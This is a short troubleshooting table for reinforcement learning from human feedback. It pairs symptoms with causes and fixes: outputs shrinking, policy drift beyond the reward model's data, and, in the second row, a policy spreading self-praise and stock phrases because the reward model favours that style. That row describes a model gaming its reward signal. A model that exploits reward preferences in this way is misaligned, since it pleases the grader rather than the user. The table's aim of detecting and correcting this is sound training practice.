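| Outputs become much shorter in the first few steps | A poorly initialised value model or a low λ | Pretrain the value model and raise λ before changing the reward |
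| Self-praise, closing offers or stock phrases spread | The reward model favours a style | Add preference pairs in which the answer with that style loses |
| KL divergence grows quickly and the text becomes odd | The policy has moved beyond the reward model's training data | Stop earlier or strengthen the KL penalty, and check that long traces don't shrink as a result |
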